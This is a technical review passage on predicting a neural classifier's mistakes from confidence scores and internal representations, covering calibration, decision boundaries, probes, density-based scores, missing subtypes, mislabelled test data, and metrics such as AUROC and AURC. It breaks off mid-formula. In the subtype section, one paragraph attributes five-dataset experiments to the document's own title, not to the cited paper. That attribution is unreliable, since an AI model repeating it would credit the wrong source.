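# Predicting a Classifier's Mistakes from Its Internal Representations: Confident and Borderline Errors

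## Confidence, decision boundaries and the two kinds of mistake

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and attach a probability to every prediction. Even accurate classifiers sometimes choose the wrong class, sometimes by a small margin and sometimes with a probability close to 100%. Error prediction means trying to tell whether a single prediction is wrong without knowing the true label. The classifier's own probability is the simplest tool for this and often a good one. But a network computes hundreds or thousands of internal numbers to produce that probability, and researchers have searched them for signs of mistakes that the probability does not reveal. Researchers still disagree about how much these numbers improve error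 prediction, and for which mistakes.

### From input to confidence

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers (the activations) into another. Each list is called a representation, or embedding, of the input. The most important one here comes from the penultimate layer, the last before the class scores. In ViT-B/16, a widely used image model, it has 768 entries (Shin and Kim, 2026, *A Canary in the Neural Mine*).

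The final layer is linear. It holds a weight vector $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for each class $k$, and from the representation $h$ it computes one raw score per class, the logit $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. The probability it assigns to that class is its confidence, which much of the literature calls the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

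A toy classifier has three classes, represents each photograph with two numbers, and has constants of zero. Its weight vectors are (2, 0) for cat, (1, 1) for dog and (−2, 5) for fox. One photograph has the representation (2, 1).

| Class | Logit | Exponential of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2×2 + 0×1 = 4 | 54.6 | 70.5% |
| Dog | 1×2 + 1×1 = 3 | 20.1 | 25.9% |
| Fox | −2×2 + 5×1 = 1 | 2.7 | 3.5% |

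The classifier predicts "cat" with 70.5% confidence. The margin, the gap between the two highest logits, is 4 − 3 = 1.

### How far is the boundary?

The decision boundary is the set of points where two classes tie for the highest score. Because the last layer is linear, the boundary in representation space is made of flat pieces, one for each pair of classes that meet. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, give the distance from a representation to the piece between the predicted class $i$ and a rival $j$:

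$$d_{ij} = \frac{z_i - z_j}{\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert}$$

For the toy photograph, the distance to the dog boundary is 1/√2, or 0.71, and the distance to the fox boundary is 3/√41, or 0.47. So the nearest boundary is the one with fox, which has a probability of only 3.5%, rather than the one with dog, the runner-up. Yousefzadeh (2023), in *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, points out that this can happen in any such network. The margin is a reliable substitute for distance only when all the weight vectors are equally far from one another.

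Confidence can also change while the margin stays the same. If the fox logit rises from 1 to 3 and the other logits stay fixed, the margin is still 1, but the confidence drops to 57.6% because a third class now takes a substantial share of the probability.

Confidence and distance to the decision boundary usually rise and fall together, and bounds derived by Yousefzadeh partly explain why. They limit the confidence an input can get based on its distance to the nearest boundary in representation space. Yousefzadeh worked them out for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Confidence must be at least 90% for any input 5.07 or more units from the boundary, and at most 60% for any input within 0.42 units. Low confidence therefore occurs only near a boundary. But the average distance in that network is about 5, and the bounds are loose between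 0.42 and 5.07 units. At a distance of 3, they allow anything from about 61% to 95%.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) describes how softmax probabilities saturate far from the decision boundary. With two classes, a logit margin of 7 gives a confidence of 99.9%, and doubling the margin to 14 adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. Two predictions at very different distances from the boundary can therefore have the same confidence after rounding.

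Distance to the boundary can also be measured in the input, as the smallest change to the pixels that flips the predicted class. Nobody can compute this exactly for a deep network, so researchers estimate it by attacking the image with small changes. Ngnawé and colleagues did so for networks trained to withstand such attacks and found that the pixel distance correlated with the logit margin in most of them, at up to 0.86, but only weakly in two. The meaning of "close to the boundary" therefore depends on the space in which the distance is measured. Below, it means a small margin between the class scores unless another space is named.

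### Two kinds of mistake, and an arbitrary cut

A high-confidence mistake is a wrong prediction whose confidence exceeds a stated threshold, usually written τ. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, use the older name "unknown unknowns" for these mistakes. They draw them as patches deep inside a class's region and low-confidence errors as a fringe along the decision boundary. A borderline mistake is a wrong prediction with a small margin, like those in the fringe.

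If the toy photograph really shows a dog, whether "cat" at 70.5% counts as a confident mistake depends on τ. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020) reports that work on two-class problems typically sets τ at 0.65, which makes this mistake a confident one. It would not be confident with τ at 0.9, and nothing in the network provides a reason to choose one value over the other.

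The number of mistakes that count as confident can depend heavily on the confidence threshold. The plant-disease classifier in *CropCop* (2026) made 252 mistakes on 16,363 test images. Of these, 82 had a confidence above 0.95, 18 above 0.99, and none above 0.999.

Using the same confidence threshold for all classifiers does not fully settle which errors count as confident, because classifiers spread their confidence differently. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared models that judge whether generated text contains false or inconsistent content. Most of them made 10–30% of their errors with a confidence of 0.9 or more. For gpt-6-sol the share was 69%, but it made 88% of all its decisions at that confidence level.

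In some problems, nearly all mistakes occur near the decision boundary. *Ductility Design Rules for Tungsten based Refractory High Entropy Alloys* (2026) used a support vector classifier, a model that learns a separating boundary directly. The median distance from that boundary was 0.745 for misclassified alloys and 1.233 for correctly classified ones. Image networks show the same tendency but also make some confident mistakes. Inoue (2019), in *Adaptive Ensemble Prediction for Deep Neural Networks based on Confidence Level*, sorted 50,000 photographs by the confidence of an older network, GoogLeNet, and found that 43 of the 5,000 most confident predictions were wrong. Inoue suspects that such mistakes arise where the network has missed a boundary.

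### Fifty mistakes in a thousand

Are those 43 mistakes a defect? Not necessarily. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 predictions made at 80% confidence, 80 should be right. Of 1,000 made at 95%, about 50 should be *wrong*. A calibrated classifier that never erred at 95% would be a contradiction. Bennette and colleagues criticise earlier searches for confident mistakes on just this ground: a search that turns up errors at the rate the confidence already implies has found no special weakness.

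Real networks can miss this ideal by being either overconfident or underconfident. Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their day were overconfident, so the 95% group would contain more than the expected 50 mistakes. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer image models such as ConvNeXt were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A correction fitted on held-out data can fix much of either problem, at least on similar data.

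Calibration, however, only describes groups of predictions. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, stress that a perfectly calibrated classifier can give the same confidence to predictions whose true chances of being right differ. Two imaginary cases show why this matters. In the first, each of the 1,000 predictions has exactly a 95% chance of being right given everything the network has computed. The 50 mistakes then fall at random, and no study of the network's internals can pick them out in advance. In the second, 900 of the predictions have a 99% chance of being right and 100 have a 59% chance. The expected number of mistakes is still 50 (9 + 41), and calibration at 95% is still perfect, but anyone who could recognise the group of 100 could expect to find 41 of the 50 mistakes by checking a tenth of the predictions.

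Confidence alone doesn't distinguish these cases. The central question in predicting confident mistakes is whether anything inside the network separates the 50 from the other 950, and this has to be tested experimentally for each classifier.

### Error prediction as a task

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, set the problem out as a standard task: given a trained classifier and a new example, predict whether the classifier will get it wrong. Arunan (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, gives a compact formal version. The classifier is frozen, meaning that its weights no longer change. For an input $x$ with true label $y$ and predicted label $\hat{y}$, define the failure indicator

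$$e = \mathbf{1}[\hat{y} \neq y]$$

which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. An error predictor is a function that estimates $e$ without access to $y$. It may use the confidence, the internal activations, or both. It leaves the classifier's answers as they are and only adds a suspicion score to each.

The most direct way to use the activations is to train a probe, a small and usually linear model, on them while the network stays frozen. *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (2026) does this for networks that outline tumours in scans. The method involves running labelled cases through the network, recording internal features for each, marking each output 0 for correct or 1 for failure, and fitting a logistic regression or a tree-based model to predict the mark. The logistic version converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability of failure.

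A probe that predicts mistakes has to be trained on examples of them, and a good classifier makes few. It makes almost none on its own training data, so the examples have to come from held-out data. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to fit error predictors for a network with a 512-number representation. The network misclassified 76 of the images, so a linear probe on the full representation would have had more weights than examples of mistakes.

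What a probe learns may also not apply under distribution shift, when the data a classifier is used on differs from its training data, such as images from a new hospital's scanner or photographs taken in fog. Hekler and colleagues tested image networks on 95 artificially corrupted versions of ImageNet and on two sets of new photographs. They found that shift generally raised confidence relative to accuracy, most of all in the older networks. In the extreme case, an input has no right answer. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. They treat detecting unfamiliar inputs as a separate task from predicting mistakes, which is reasonable because a classifier can still label an unfamiliar picture correctly or get an ordinary one wrong.

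Most studies score an error predictor by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen mistake gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct prediction. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a classifier makes two mistakes, at confidences of 60% and 95%, and three correct predictions, at 70%, 90% and 98%, and the error predictor gives higher suspicion scores to less confident predictions. The mistake at 60% scores higher than all three correct predictions, but the mistake at 95% scores higher than only the one at 98%. Of the six pairs of a mistake and a correct prediction, four are ranked correctly, so the AUROC is 0.67. Both incorrectly ranked pairs include the confident mistake.

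On real classifiers, plain confidence does much better than this. Gogulapati measured an AUROC of 0.923 for it on a single trained network that misclassified 708 of 10,000 test images. Of those mistakes, 425 were among the 1,000 least confident predictions, and only 8 were among the 5,000 most confident. The AUROC therefore depends almost entirely on the 700 mistakes in the less confident half. Ranking the other 8 perfectly would raise it by at most 0.011, so a method could catch all of this network's very confident mistakes and barely improve the AUROC.

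Confident errors can still matter out of proportion to their number, because people often set up classifiers to accept confident predictions automatically and send the rest to a person. Guo and colleagues give the example of an automated diagnosis that passes to a doctor when confidence is low. Shin and Kim point out that a confident error goes through such a system unreviewed. In *CropCop*, a threshold meant to accept 95% of images let through about 51 of the 252 mistakes. The other 200 or so were among roughly 850 images held back for review, where a person could catch them but would also have to check some 650 correct predictions. A better error predictor could help by flagging some of the 51 or by reducing the number of images held for review.

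## Where confident and borderline mistakes come from

Borderline mistakes mostly occur when an input fits two classes, or when there are too few training examples near the boundary to determine its position. Confident mistakes more often occur when a subgroup is missing from the training data, when the representation does not encode a relevant distinction, or when an input is unlike anything in the training data. Wrong labels in the test set also make some correct, confident predictions look like mistakes.

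### Ambiguous inputs and loose boundaries

ImageNet gives each photograph one label, even when the photograph shows a computer mouse, a keyboard and a desk. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set and found objects from more than one class in 33.3% of them. A classifier that recognises two objects in a photograph tends to split its probability between them, so if it chooses the one that isn't the official label, the margin is often small. Better models do not necessarily help. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that progress on the most ambiguous pairs of classes had largely stalled, possibly because the photographs in the two classes overlap.

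If the classes do differ but there are few examples near the boundary, its position depends partly on chance. Inoue trained two GoogLeNet networks that differed only in their random numbers and averaged their probabilities. Averaging removed mistakes among the less confident predictions but hardly any among the more confident ones. Both networks chose the same wrong class on all 43 mistakes in the most confident tenth of predictions, and they disagreed on only 3 of the 139 mistakes in the next tenth. Chance in training can therefore explain many borderline mistakes but very few confident ones.

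Meek (2016), in *A Characterization of Prediction Errors*, gives a test for whether a missing training example caused a mistake. The test adds the misclassified input to the training set with its correct label and retrains the classifier. If the new classifier gets everything in the enlarged set right, the mistake was a "boundary error". If it doesn't, the mistake was a learner error if some classifier of the same type would fit the enlarged set but training did not find it, or a representation error if no such classifier exists. Meek proves that these three categories, together with wrong training labels, cover every mistake.

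The name "boundary error" is a little misleading because the test ignores the margin. Even a very confident mistake counts if one extra training example corrects it. A large network can memorise almost any single example, so nearly all its mistakes would count as boundary errors. The scheme separates the causes of mistakes better for a linear classifier on a frozen representation.

### What the training data and the representation leave out

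A representation error can be confident or borderline, depending on how common the misclassified inputs are among those that share their representation. Suppose a network gives practically the same representation to 100 training photographs, 95 of dogs and five of foxes. A well-fitted last layer will predict "dog" for all of them at about 95% confidence and be wrong about the foxes. With 55 dogs and 45 foxes, the same flaw produces borderline mistakes, at about 55% confidence. A probe on these representations cannot pick out the foxes in either case, because they are represented practically the same way as the dogs. Only an earlier layer or another model could still contain the information needed to tell them apart.

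If two training objects have identical features but different labels, one label may be wrong, or the features may lack the property that separates the objects. Meek calls the second case feature blindness and shows that no program can always distinguish it from a labelling mistake, so a person has to examine the objects.

Training data can also lack a whole subgroup. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) give the example of a car detector trained without any snow-covered cars. They list noisy inputs and a move from still photographs to video as other sources of repeated errors. To catch these errors, they wrote simple checks, such as one that flags a car that disappears for a single frame. The checks caught many errors, some of them in the top tenth by confidence. People can also look for missing subgroups by paying for labels on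 well-chosen inputs.

### Sorting suspect predictions by density

*What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?* (Sun, van Breugel and colleagues, 2022) defines scores for several of these causes, computed from the representation. Its method, DAUC (Density-based Approach for Uncertainty Categorization), takes predictions that another method has marked as uncertain and sorts them by likely cause. It uses a kernel $\kappa$, a function that is large for two nearby representations and shrinks towards zero as they move apart.

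The first step measures how crowded the neighbourhood of an input is. With $g(x)$ for the representation of $x$, the latent density over a set $D$ of $N$ examples is

$$p(x \mid D) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\tilde{x} \in D} \kappa[g(x), g(\tilde{x})]$$

and the outlier score is its inverse over the training set:

$$T_{\text{OOD}}(x) = \frac{1}{p(x \mid D_{\text{train}})}$$

DAUC marks an input as an outlier (OOD, for out-of-distribution) if its density is lower than that of every training example.

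The next step uses a held-out validation set. Sun and colleagues group its examples by true class $c_1$ and predicted class $c_2$, and write $C_{c_1 \mapsto c_2}$ for each group. The average similarity of $x$ to each group gives one entry of the confusion density matrix:

$$P_{c_1,c_2}(x) = \frac{1}{|C_{c_1 \mapsto c_2}|} \sum_{\tilde{x} \in C_{c_1 \mapsto c_2}} \kappa[g(x), g(\tilde{x})]$$

An ordinary confusion matrix counts the mistakes of a whole classifier, whereas this one is computed afresh for each input. Two scores come from it, with $\hat{c}$ for the class predicted for $x$:

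$$T_{\text{Bnd}}(x) = \sum_{c \neq \hat{c}} P_{c,c}(x) \qquad\qquad T_{\text{IDM}}(x) = \sum_{c \neq \hat{c}} P_{c,\hat{c}}(x)$$

The boundary score $T_{\text{Bnd}}$ is high if $x$ lies near examples that the classifier correctly put in other classes. The score $T_{\text{IDM}}$, for in-distribution misclassification, is high if $x$ lies near examples that the classifier wrongly put in the same class as $x$. Each score has a threshold, and an input can exceed both. Sun and colleagues suggest setting the thresholds from the validation error rate, so a 20% error rate would mean flagging the top 20% of inputs.

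The toy photograph from before has representation (2, 1) and the prediction "cat". Suppose the kernel is $e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is the distance, and the validation set has two correctly classified foxes at (2, 2) and (2, 3), two dogs mistaken for cats at (2.5, 1) and (4, 1), and nothing else nearby except cats. The foxes have similarities of 0.61 and 0.14, so the boundary score, which is their average, is 0.37. The dogs have similarities of 0.88 and 0.14, so the misclassification score, also an average, is 0.51.

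One weakness of the formula is that each entry is an average over its group, so two misclassified dogs count as much as 2,000 would, and any number of correctly classified cats at the same spot would leave $T_{\text{IDM}}$ unchanged. The score measures resemblance to past mistakes, not the probability of error.

Sun and colleagues first tried DAUC on two-moons, a standard two-dimensional dataset of points in two interlocking crescents. They added a small cluster for each class on the far side of the other class's crescent, and added outliers to the test data. A straight-line classifier made mistakes near its line, on the outliers and in the two clusters, and DAUC put each group in the expected category. Moving the line slightly could fix some of the mistakes near it. Fixing the mistakes in the clusters requires a different representation or model, and these are the closest to confident mistakes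 in this test.

Sun and colleagues tested DAUC on a small convolutional network trained on Dirty-MNIST, which mixes ordinary handwritten digits with artificial ones halfway between two digits. The test set also includes 1,000 pictures of clothing. They scored DAUC by F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cases found. DAUC's F1 was 1.00 for the clothing, 0.96 for the ambiguous digits and 0.92 for the misclassified ones. The test set for misclassification was half mistakes, so flagging every example would already score 0.67. On a similar set built from CIFAR-10 photographs, the F1 for misclassified images was only 0.71. If that set was also half mistakes, DAUC did little better there than flagging every image. Sun and colleagues give no figure for plain confidence on the same examples, so the results do not show that the density scores add anything to it.

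Sun and colleagues also used DAUC to compare three uncertainty methods on Dirty-MNIST. A deep ensemble, which measures disagreement among separately trained networks, ranked the clothing as most uncertain, and almost all of its 5% most uncertain examples were outliers. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off, ranked some of the clothing among the *most* certain examples. They suspect that extreme inputs saturate the network, so that it gives the same output whichever parts are off. On the CIFAR-10 version, a Bayesian neural network, which treats its weights as uncertain, eventually found most outliers but flagged fewer boundary cases and known misclassifications than the ensemble did, so a method can be good at detecting one cause of error and poor at detecting another.

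### Subtypes missing from the training data

Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained networks to recognise broad categories, such as "dog" or "big cat", on only some of the subtypes in each category and tested them on the others. A photograph of an unseen subtype still has a correct answer and looks ordinary.

"Predicting a Classifier's Mistakes from Its Internal Representations: Confident and Borderline Errors" reports experiments on five datasets. ImageNet-25 has 25 categories, with 383 seen subtypes and 3,872 unseen ones. Living-17 and Nonliving-26, from the BREEDS benchmark, have two seen and two unseen subtypes per category. iNaturalist-25 has 25 biological orders, with 3,427 seen species and 3,427 unseen ones. CIFAR-100, with 60 seen and 40 unseen classes, was a low-resolution check. AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T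 were all trained from scratch, but only AlexNet and ResNet-18 were trained on CIFAR-100.

On all 22 pairings of dataset and architecture, accuracy fell much further than confidence. Accuracy fell 29–40 points and confidence 7–16 on every dataset except iNaturalist, where accuracy fell 7–13 points and confidence 2–4. The table gives the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50 on the other datasets. Its last column gives the AUROC of plain confidence as an error predictor.

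| Dataset | Accuracy, seen → unseen | Mean confidence, seen → unseen | AUROC, seen → unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 91.0% → 60.7% | 93.4% → 82.3% | 0.93 → 0.78 |
| Living-17 | 89.2% → 56.8% | 93.4% → 84.4% | 0.93 → 0.75 |
| Nonliving-26 | 84.0% → 45.3% | 88.1% → 71.8% | 0.92 → 0.76 |
| iNaturalist-25 | 76.2% → 63.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 0.90 → 0.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.7% → 44.8% | 90.9% → 78.5% | 0.89 → 0.73 |

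When the training data lacks some subtypes of a category, the classifier makes many confident mistakes, and its confidence becomes worse at ranking mistakes below correct predictions, though it still does much better than chance. In individual categories, the classifier can get almost every photograph of an unseen subtype wrong. With three kinds of big cat in its training data, ResNet-50 recognised 96% of new photographs of those three but only 5% of photographs of other big cats, and its confidence on the latter was still about 86%. For dogs, with 117 subtypes in the training data, accuracy fell only from 98.7% on seen subtypes to 96.0% on unseen ones.

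Variety in the training data seems to protect the dogs. Su and colleagues varied the number of subtypes per category from one to four while keeping the number of images fixed. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence. With one subtype per category, this error was 31 points higher on unseen subtypes than on seen ones. With four, it was 23 points higher.

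To test whether the same thing happens whenever accuracy drops, Su and colleagues applied 15 standard corruptions to photographs of the *seen* subtypes. For each corruption, they estimated the severity at which ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it did on unseen subtypes. At equal accuracy loss, corruption lowered confidence by 17.3 points on average, compared with 9.9 for unseen subtypes. Corruption lowered confidence more on all four datasets compared, though on iNaturalist only three corruptions could be matched for accuracy loss.

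Recalibration helped only partly. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one constant, which Su and colleagues fitted on held-out photographs of seen subtypes. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-25, it reduced the calibration error on unseen subtypes from 21.7 points to 17.8, and on iNaturalist from 19.3 to 8.3. A constant fitted on the unseen subtypes reduced their error to 2–5 points but raised the error on seen subtypes to about 10. Applying a separate constant to each group would require knowing which photographs show unseen subtypes.

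Standard outlier scores mostly don't provide that knowledge. Confidence and the energy score, which combines all the logits, separated unseen from seen subtypes with an AUROC of 0.70–0.74 on the ImageNet-based datasets and 0.56 on iNaturalist. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of photographs of seen subtypes, confidence flagged at most 16% of photographs of unseen ones. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a representation lies from the nearest class centre, did slightly worse than guessing (0.45–0.47). Su and colleagues argue that this happens because a network trained only on broad labels gives all subtypes of a category similar representations.

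A further test supports this. Using a network already trained on ImageNet's 1,000 narrower classes raised the Mahalanobis AUROC on ImageNet-25 from 0.45 to 0.75 and lowered the excess calibration error from 19.2 points to 12.8. The AUROCs measure how well these outlier scores detect new subtypes rather than mistakes, but they suggest that how useful a representation is for finding such gaps depends heavily on the labels used to train it.

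### When the embeddings change

A classifier can also receive unfamiliar representations because the network that produces them has changed. Companies often train a small safety classifier on a language model's frozen embeddings and may keep using the classifier after they update the model. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such a change in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained logistic regression to recognise toxic comments from the embeddings of two Qwen models, using 7,000 comments from a balanced set of 10,000. They then altered the embeddings of 2,000 test comments.

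Sahoo and colleagues disturbed embeddings artificially rather than testing a real model update. They scaled each embedding to length one, disturbed it by an amount $\sigma$ using random noise, a shift in one fixed direction or a rotation, and scaled it back. The AUROC for telling toxic from harmless comments started at 0.85–0.90 and dropped to 0.50 at $\sigma$ = 0.028. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, while mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Of the misclassifications, 72% were "high confidence", defined as a probability of at least 0.8 for the predicted class. That threshold is low for a two-class problem, where confidence cannot be below 0.5.

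Logistic regression computes one score per comment. The sign of the score decides the class, and its size sets the confidence. Strong noise flips many signs but leaves the scores as large as before.

Sahoo and colleagues describe a disturbance of $\sigma$ = 0.02 as a turn of about one degree. That fits the shift in a fixed direction, but their formula for random noise disturbs each of 896 dimensions independently. The combined disturbance has a length of about 0.6, which turns the embedding by roughly 31 degrees. They also report that the AUROC collapses under the fixed shift, which is puzzling because adding nearly the same amount to every comment's score should barely affect the AUROC.

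The 72% figure should be treated with caution because it doesn't match another result from Sahoo and colleagues. They report that 38.4% of all test comments got a confident wrong prediction, which at 51.7% accuracy would make about 80% of the mistakes confident. Also, once a classifier is reduced to guessing, the confident share of its mistakes mostly reflects how often it is confident at all. The experiment does show that a classifier can lose nearly all its accuracy while its average confidence stays fairly high, but it provides little evidence about how often real model updates cause this.

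### When the label is wrong

Some answers counted as confident mistakes are correct, and the answer key is wrong. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes a quiz question whose official answer credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles. The model correctly answered eight but was marked wrong. Correcting this and similar cases raised the measured accuracy of two language models by three and four points.

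Some ImageNet photographs have the wrong label, such as one labelled "pier" that shows a suspension bridge. Estimates of how many vary. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) first estimated that 6% of the labels in the validation set were wrong. The estimate rose to nearly 20% after experts checked images that the paper's automatic filter had not flagged. Volkov and colleagues estimate about 12%, including the 3.8% of photographs that show no ImageNet class.

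Their figures also imply that at least a third of the apparent mistakes made by EVA-02, the most accurate model they tested, were label errors. EVA-02 disagreed with the original label on about 4,170 of the 48,114 photographs that show at least one ImageNet class. In about 1,400 of those cases, the annotators had rejected the original label and the model's prediction matched a new one.

Yet its accuracy rose by only 0.05 points under the new labels, so about as many predictions must have lost credit as gained it. The ones that lost credit had matched the rejected labels. Wrong test labels create false mistakes and hide real ones, and an error predictor that flags a hidden mistake is scored as wrong.

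*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports the most thorough recent count of label errors. A team checked all 400,000 scanned pages of this standard 16-class document collection over about two years and found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong. Across eleven models, 38% to 53% of the test pages where the prediction differed from the label had a wrong or doubtful label. The predictions on these pages were not always right, because about half of the mislabelled pages fit none of the 16 classes.

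Many of the wrong labels follow a pattern, and models learn it. When Larson and Leach relabelled 3,878 "letters", 84% were memos. The test set also has 54 placeholder pages, which show only a notice that the document image is not available online. All 45 classifiers trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for every placeholder, because most such pages carry that label. For 43 of the pages, that prediction counts as correct under the original labels, although a placeholder belongs to no class. Larson and Leach warn that a model trained on such data assigns high confidence to the wrong labels, which makes the label errors hard to find automatically. A standard method that looks for disagreement between labels and predicted probabilities found less than a quarter of these errors.

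Wrong labels matter most among the most confident predictions, where real mistakes are rarest. Two networks that both recognise a mislabelled photograph will confidently agree on a class that is counted as wrong, so some of the 43 mistakes that Inoue's two networks shared may come from wrong labels. In Gogulapati's CIFAR-10 test, a label error rate of 0.16% among the 5,000 most confident predictions would be enough to produce all eight mistakes in that group. Checking eight labels by hand takes a few minutes and should come before any attempt to explain such mistakes from the network's activations.

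## How error prediction is scored and what it must beat

Suppose a classifier makes 10,000 predictions on correctly labelled test data and reports only two levels of confidence. It reports high confidence in 9,000 predictions, of which 180 are wrong, and low confidence in the other 1,000, of which 400 are wrong. Reviewing only the low-confidence predictions would find 69% of the 580 mistakes without looking inside the network. An error predictor that uses the network's activations has to beat this method and several others that don't use them.

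### A ladder of baselines

Each of these six baselines helps rule out a different explanation for a good result.

| Baseline | What it uses | What beating it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | Nothing about the individual prediction | The method does better than chance |
| Plain confidence | The highest class probability | The method improves on a number that costs nothing extra |
| Logit-trained model | All the class scores, and labelled examples of mistakes | The representation offers usable information that the class scores lack |
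| Surface-feature model | Simple properties of the input, such as brightness or text length | The method does more than spot obviously difficult inputs |
| Separate network | The raw input | The classifier's own activations are useful, beyond what a second model can learn from the input |
| Oracle | The true labels | Nothing can beat it; it marks the room for improvement |

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of error prediction. The classifier in the example has an overall error rate of 5.8%, so a program that never predicts a mistake is right 94.2% of the time.

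Confidence can be measured in several ways, and some predict errors much less well than others. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) compared these measures on four image networks and four datasets. The average AUROC was 0.876 for the highest probability, 0.874 for the margin and 0.870 for entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. The energy score averaged only 0.784, so beating it alone is weak evidence that a method predicts errors well.

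The decisive control for a claim about representations is the model trained on all the logits. The logits are a linear function of the penultimate representation, so a linear probe with weights $w_i - w_j$ can reproduce the difference between any two of them. For the toy photograph from earlier, the weights (1, −1) turn the representation (2, 1) into 1, the margin between cat and dog. A probe with a hidden layer can approximate the confidence itself. A probe may therefore reach a high AUROC only by recomputing the confidence.

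A probe that beats plain confidence may still be using only information in the logits. Confidence reduces the logits to one number, but a trained model can use all of them. It might learn that "cat" predictions are wrong more often than "fox" predictions at the same confidence. The probe also learns from labelled mistakes, which plain confidence doesn't use. A model trained on the logits has both advantages if it gets the same training examples and is as flexible as the probe. If the probe beats this model too, that is good evidence that the representation provides information about errors beyond what the logits provide.

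How much of the representation's information can be lost in the logits depends partly on the number of classes. A network with a 512-number representation and ten classes computes only ten logits, so many different representations produce the same logits. ViT-B/16 computes 1,000 logits from 768 numbers when it classifies ImageNet photographs. Shin and Kim point out that a final layer of this shape can preserve the whole representation, although the confidence computed from the logits cannot. A penultimate-layer probe on such a network could still beat a model trained on the logits, but only because the same information is easier to learn from in the penultimate layer.

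The two baselines that use the input test whether the mistakes can be predicted without the classifier's internals. A probe might flag dark photographs because the classifier often gets them wrong, and a simple brightness measurement would flag them just as well. A separate network trained to predict the mistakes from the raw input can pick up subtler signs of difficulty. If it predicts them as well as the probe does, the prediction doesn't require access to the internals.

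### What the measures reward

The AUROC of the two-level confidence score is the probability that a randomly chosen mistake has lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct prediction, with ties counted as half. The mistake is unconfident and the correct prediction confident in 65% of such pairs, and both have the same confidence in another 33%. The AUROC is therefore 0.65 + 0.33/2, or about 0.81.

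A precision-recall curve describes the same ranking for someone reviewing flagged predictions. Precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, and recall is the share of all mistakes that get flagged. Flagging the unconfident tenth gives 40% precision and 69% recall. The area under the curve averages precision over all levels of recall. A random ranking scores the overall error rate, here 0.058, while the two-level score gets about 0.31 if the order within each group is random. For a classifier that is wrong 30% of the time, 0.31 would be almost no better than random, so this area is hard to compare between classifiers. The area increases most when mistakes are ranked at the very top, and a confident mistake far down the list adds little to it.

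Selective classification looks at the predictions that remain after a system rejects the most suspect ones. Coverage is the share of predictions that the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them:

$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{accepted mistakes}}{\text{accepted predictions}}$$

In the example, accepting only the confident predictions gives 90% coverage and a selective risk of 2%, while accepting every prediction raises the risk to 5.8%. The risk-coverage curve plots the risk at every coverage, and the area under it (AURC) is the average risk, so lower is better. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) describes AURC as the foremost measure for systems that accept only some predictions.

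AURC improves with the classifier's accuracy as well as with the quality of the ranking. To isolate the ranking, many researchers report excess AURC, which subtracts the AURC that an oracle would get with the same classifier. Shin and Kim use it to compare networks of different accuracy. But *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that excess AURC still depends on accuracy, and also raises a more basic objection to AURC.

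Their objection is that AURC gives very confident mistakes too much weight. Line up $N$ predictions from most to least confident, and suppose there is a mistake a fraction $u$ of the way down. The system accepts this mistake at every coverage $c$ from $u$ to 1, and each time it adds $1/(Nc)$ to the selective risk. Its total contribution to AURC is about

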